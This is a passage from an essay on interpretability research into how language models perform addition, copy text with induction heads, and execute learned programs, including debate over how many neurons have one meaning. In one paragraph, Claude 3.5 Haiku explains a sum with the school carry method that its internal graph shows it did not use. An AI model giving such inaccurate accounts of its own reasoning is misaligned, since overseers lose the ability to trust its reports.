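Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock, and take the helix for a + b as compelling evidence that all three models use it. The helix is good evidence for the result of the calculation but weaker evidence for the method, because the Pizza algorithm also ends with the sine and cosine of the summed angle. A helix for the sum therefore can't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. It also doesn't explain by itself why GPT-J gets nearly a fifth of the sums wrong.

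### Rough size and last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a substitute for its MLP layers made of "features", each of which is active on few inputs and is usually easier to label than a neuron. They graphed how these features affect each other on individual prompts, with one graph per prompt, then tested parts of the graphs by changing the corresponding values in the original model.

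For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths:

1. **Rough size.** Some features respond to numbers near 36 and near 60, and lead to features for a total of about 92.
2. **Last digit.** Other features respond to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and lead to features for an answer ending in 5.
3. **Combination.** Later features bring the two results together and support 95.

This method doesn't need a separate step for carrying. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate less than 5 away from the true total is enough to identify it. An estimate of 92 gives 95, which is 3 away, rather than 85, which is 7 away. A poor estimate would give an answer that is wrong by exactly 10.

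The last-digit step works like a small lookup table with an entry for each pair of digits. Claude reuses these entries in other settings. For example, the feature for 6 and 9 also became active when Claude was predicting the publication year of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, which amounts to adding 36 to 1959. A part in a program would be expected to be reused like this, although this part is itself a table.

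When the researchers asked Claude how it had worked out the sum, it gave the method taught in school (add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens), but the graph contained no such procedure.

Lindsey and colleagues don't give a figure for how much of Claude's arithmetic these paths explain. They report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, across all subjects. Their graphs also leave out what determines which positions attention heads read from. Their account of 36 + 59 therefore describes one prompt in detail but provides less evidence about how the model handles addition in general.

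### Do the three accounts conflict?

The three teams largely describe the same kind of calculation in different terms. For example, Nikankin and colleagues would count a neuron that is active when the answer ends in 5 as a heuristic. In the helix account, the same neuron helps to mark a position on the circle with period 10. In Claude, a feature with the same pattern would belong to the last-digit path. Neurons that respond to a range of answers could similarly contribute to the helix's line or its circle with period 100, or to Claude's rough estimate.

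Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found direct evidence of this connection in Llama 3.1 8B. They studied questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and hours. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and might have moved six places round from August.

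The researchers tested this by moving the model's internal representation of the sum between prompts. When they moved it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved it from a month question into an unrelated sum, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high. For example, moving the sum for "six months after August" raised the probability of both 14 and 114. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't need to represent hundreds for months. The waves they found also have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point in every wave.

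The researchers trained linear maps to find where the model stores the sum, and these maps might perform part of the computation themselves. But the researchers trained the maps for addition and for months separately, and never trained them to make swaps between the two tasks succeed. The success of those swaps would be hard to explain if the tasks did not share a representation.

Feucht and colleagues then found 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons, that help with addition in all four tasks. The neurons fall into separate groups, and each group calculates the sum for one period. A single neuron would look like a heuristic on its own, even though its group computes one part of a trigonometric sum.

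"Bag" is therefore a misleading word for addition in Llama 3.1 8B, because the rules fit together in a regular way and the model uses them for several tasks. This also helps explain some of the model's errors. Llama answers 82% of month questions correctly for gaps of up to a year, and most of its errors occur when the answer falls in the next year. When it got a month question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", swapping the sum into an addition prompt still gave the correct total (30 in this case) 63% of the time, so the model often adds correctly but fails to convert the total back to a month.

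Some disagreement remains. The interventions leave many answers unexplained. When Feucht and colleagues set the waves to a new value directly, they had to make them ten times as strong to change the model's answer reliably, so something else in the model must also affect the result. Nikankin and colleagues' account also covers multiplication and division. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to that operation, and nobody has shown that the ones for multiplication and division combine as neatly as the ones for addition.

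This study and the three earlier ones also focus on numbers that fit in one token. A fixed set of neurons can cover every case in that range, so the results don't show whether the models have a method that works for numbers of any length.

### Induction heads

The clearest small program in language models continues repeated text. Suppose a story contains the name "Okonkwo", which the model receives as the tokens "Ok", "onk" and "wo". The next time "Ok" appears, the model should predict "onk", even if the name never occurred in its training data. An attention head called an induction head makes this prediction by finding the position whose previous token was "Ok" and copying the token there, "onk". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records each position's previous token. Huang and colleagues extracted the same method as code from their copying network.

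An induction head's method also works on sequences of random tokens, which contain no familiar pairs to recall. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, far too many for a small model to store separately. The head applies the same steps to every token, so it meets the definition of a learned program.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied 34 Transformers during training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve later predictions, by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this measure improved abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. One-layer models didn't show this change, and they can't normally form induction heads because an induction head's search depends on a head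 in an earlier layer. When the researchers changed the architecture to let each key include information about the previous token, the improvement came earlier, and even one-layer models showed it.

Olsson and colleagues also removed individual heads. In small models made only of attention layers, this showed that induction heads were responsible for most of the in-context learning. For large models with MLP layers, the evidence was mainly that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved, and the researchers called this evidence correlational.

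Later work has narrowed the role of induction heads in larger models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 language models. Function vector heads carry a summary of the task that a set of examples demonstrates, such as translating words into French. Removing them harmed models' ability to learn a task from a few examples more than removing induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads earlier in training, so the simple program that induction heads run may be a stage on the way to a more general one.

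*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies heads that copy whole words or concepts, in addition to the heads that copy single tokens. With the token-copying heads removed, models tended to paraphrase passages they should have repeated exactly. Copying in a large model therefore seems to involve several related procedures. The original account of a single induction head is still correct for exact copying, but it explains less of in-context learning than it first seemed to.

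### Programs carried out in text

A language model can also follow a program by writing out its steps. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a small programming language called MicroPy and trained a Transformer with 59.5 million weights to run its programs this way. MicroPy has procedures, conditions, recursion and stored values, which are enough to express any computation.

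The network receives some procedure definitions and an expression to evaluate, and writes one small step at a time. Some steps look something up, such as the current value of x. Others rewrite an expression by a fixed rule. For example, the network rewrites IF(test, A, B) as A if the test was true and as B if it wasn't. Separate software called PENCIL deletes the intermediate steps of each finished part and keeps only the result. Without this, the text for a long program would exceed the network's limit of 4,096 tokens.

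The training programs were random, had no useful purpose, and took at most 128 lines of steps. Xu and colleagues tested the network on 252 programs they had written themselves. These programs copy or flip the bits of a binary number, add or multiply two numbers, and check or solve logic puzzles. The longest took 7,552 lines. The network predicted every token correctly in all 224,708 steps.

This is an impressive result, but many of the test programs are similar. They cover six tasks and differ mostly in their inputs. The nine addition programs, for instance, use numbers of 2 to 10 bits. Xu and colleagues also report only one training run.

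Earlier versions of the network made errors on kinds of step that were missing from their training data. One version had trained only on procedures that took at least one input, and it made seven errors in 3,544 steps on a program with a procedure that took none. One error is enough to spoil a run. Another version replaced one object's name with another when it had to copy a list of 52 stored values, longer than any it had written in training. Xu and colleagues included both kinds of step when they trained the final network, and these errors disappeared. The network had learned rules that transfer to much longer programs, provided that each step resembles the steps it trained on.

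The results also show why success with written steps is poor evidence about what happens in a single forward pass. The MicroPy network spreads an addition over many forward passes, one for each token it writes, and its longest addition took 2,365 lines. Its weights only have to contain a method for predicting the next token. That method could be a compact interpreter or a separate rule for each type of step, and Xu and colleagues didn't examine the weights to find out which.

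The written steps do carry the computation, however, because the text is the network's only memory between steps. Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 is different because the model wrote it after giving an answer it had calculated in another way. Researchers can test whether a model depends on its written steps by changing an intermediate result in the text and checking whether the final answer changes to match. If it does, the procedure runs at least partly through the text, but the test doesn't show how the weights produce each step.

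### How many neurons have one meaning?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers had long known that many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several. Cammarata argues that most of these neurons have a single central meaning that researchers failed to recognise.

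Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to both cats and cars. He says it detects V shapes, which occur in a cat's face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. It also responds to the corner of a pool table, and round shapes reduce its activity. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

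Cammarata thinks that neurons often start with one meaning and then take on related ones. A language model's neuron for the letter sequence "iy" came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some text in Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found words beginning with "pr".

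The most widely quoted figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with about 32 billion weights. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes Cammarata's estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Poles appear to be the two directions in which a neuron's value can move, up for some inputs and down for others. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main job, both poles would have one in only 81% of neurons, and the two jobs could still be different.

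As thezvi points out, the 90% is not comparable with the 1.7% from Cammarata's earlier work at OpenAI, although some people have compared them. The earlier project used GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and a stricter standard. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanation accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. For a fairer comparison on the same model, Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. That is still a large increase, but part of it may come from the change in standard.

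Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and that several of the example neurons still seem to have more than one meaning. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it, and that a harmless-looking neuron could have a different effect in combination with others.

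Nanda's objection to the definition seems right. If a label can expand from "iy" to "do it yourself", an imaginative reader could probably connect many unrelated things. A better test would be to write the label first, then use it to predict the neuron's activity on new text, including text where the neuron should stay inactive. Cammarata has promised a technical paper, which may settle some of this. It is still plausible that many neurons are easier to label than researchers had assumed, and that would be useful even if the true share were well below 90%.

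### From labelled neurons to a program

Even perfect labels would leave out how the neurons work together. Suppose a network has two neurons and two inputs that can each be 0 or 1. One neuron is 1 if at least one input is 1, and the other is 1 only if both are. If the output is the first neuron minus the second, the network computes XOR. If the output is their sum, it counts the 1s. The neurons have the same labels in both networks, but their output weights determine which program the network runs.

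In a large model such as GPT-2 XL, the 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and many calculations involve more than two neurons. Most pairs probably don't interact in any important way, but labels alone don't show which ones do.

Neurons also have to communicate through the residual stream, which has fewer entries at each position than there are neurons writing to it. In the modular addition network, 512 neurons write to 128 entries, so their signals overlap regardless of what each neuron means. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* draws a related distinction in its title, between how many meanings a neuron has and how a model fits many concepts into a limited space. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* goes further and questions whether any catalogue of readable features, however large, would completely describe a model.

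In arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues labelled 91% of the most important neurons, but the number of matching labels did not predict which problems Llama would get wrong, because the exact strengths of the neurons mattered. Feucht and colleagues made more progress with only 28 neurons because they worked out what each group calculates, where the result goes and which tasks use it. They could then predict which month the model would produce when given a sum taken from an addition problem.

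Cammarata expects understanding to become easier as more of a model is labelled, since each neuron's meaning limits what its neighbours could be doing. This may be true, and a good way to test it would be to use the labels and weights to write down a procedure for some task, then check the procedure's predictions on new inputs and after changes to the network, as researchers did for modular addition.

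### What this means for the generality claim

Language models contain learned programs. Induction heads are a clear example, and Llama's method of addition is a good candidate because it uses the same few parts for several tasks. Transformers can therefore learn programs from ordinary text as well as from data designed to teach a single rule.

The generality claim needs much more evidence, because it is about how much of a model's success on new text comes from reusable procedures. Only a small part of ordinary text depends on addition, and researchers chose arithmetic and copying partly because they already knew what a program for each would look like. Most of the detailed evidence also comes from models with 6 to 8 billion weights released between 2021 and 2024. Larger models might rely more on general procedures, or they might have room for many more special cases.

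The choice between programs and local rules is also too simple, because researchers have found networks that use local rules as parts of larger computations. Claude adds numbers using a small table of digits within a wider procedure. Each of Llama's neurons follows a local rule, but groups of them calculate waves. The MicroPy network applies local rules repeatedly to run whole programs. In all three cases, the important question is whether the rules share parts and combine in a regular way, which a list of labelled neurons can't show. Rules that do neither would count against the generality claim.

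To measure how much of a model's success comes from programs, researchers could disable the reusable procedures they have identified and compare the rise in loss on new text with the rise from disabling the same number of other components. Olsson and colleagues did something similar for in-context learning in small models. Nobody has yet run this test on a large model with procedures that cover grammar, facts and reasoning as well as copying, so the share of a large model's success that comes from programs is unknown.
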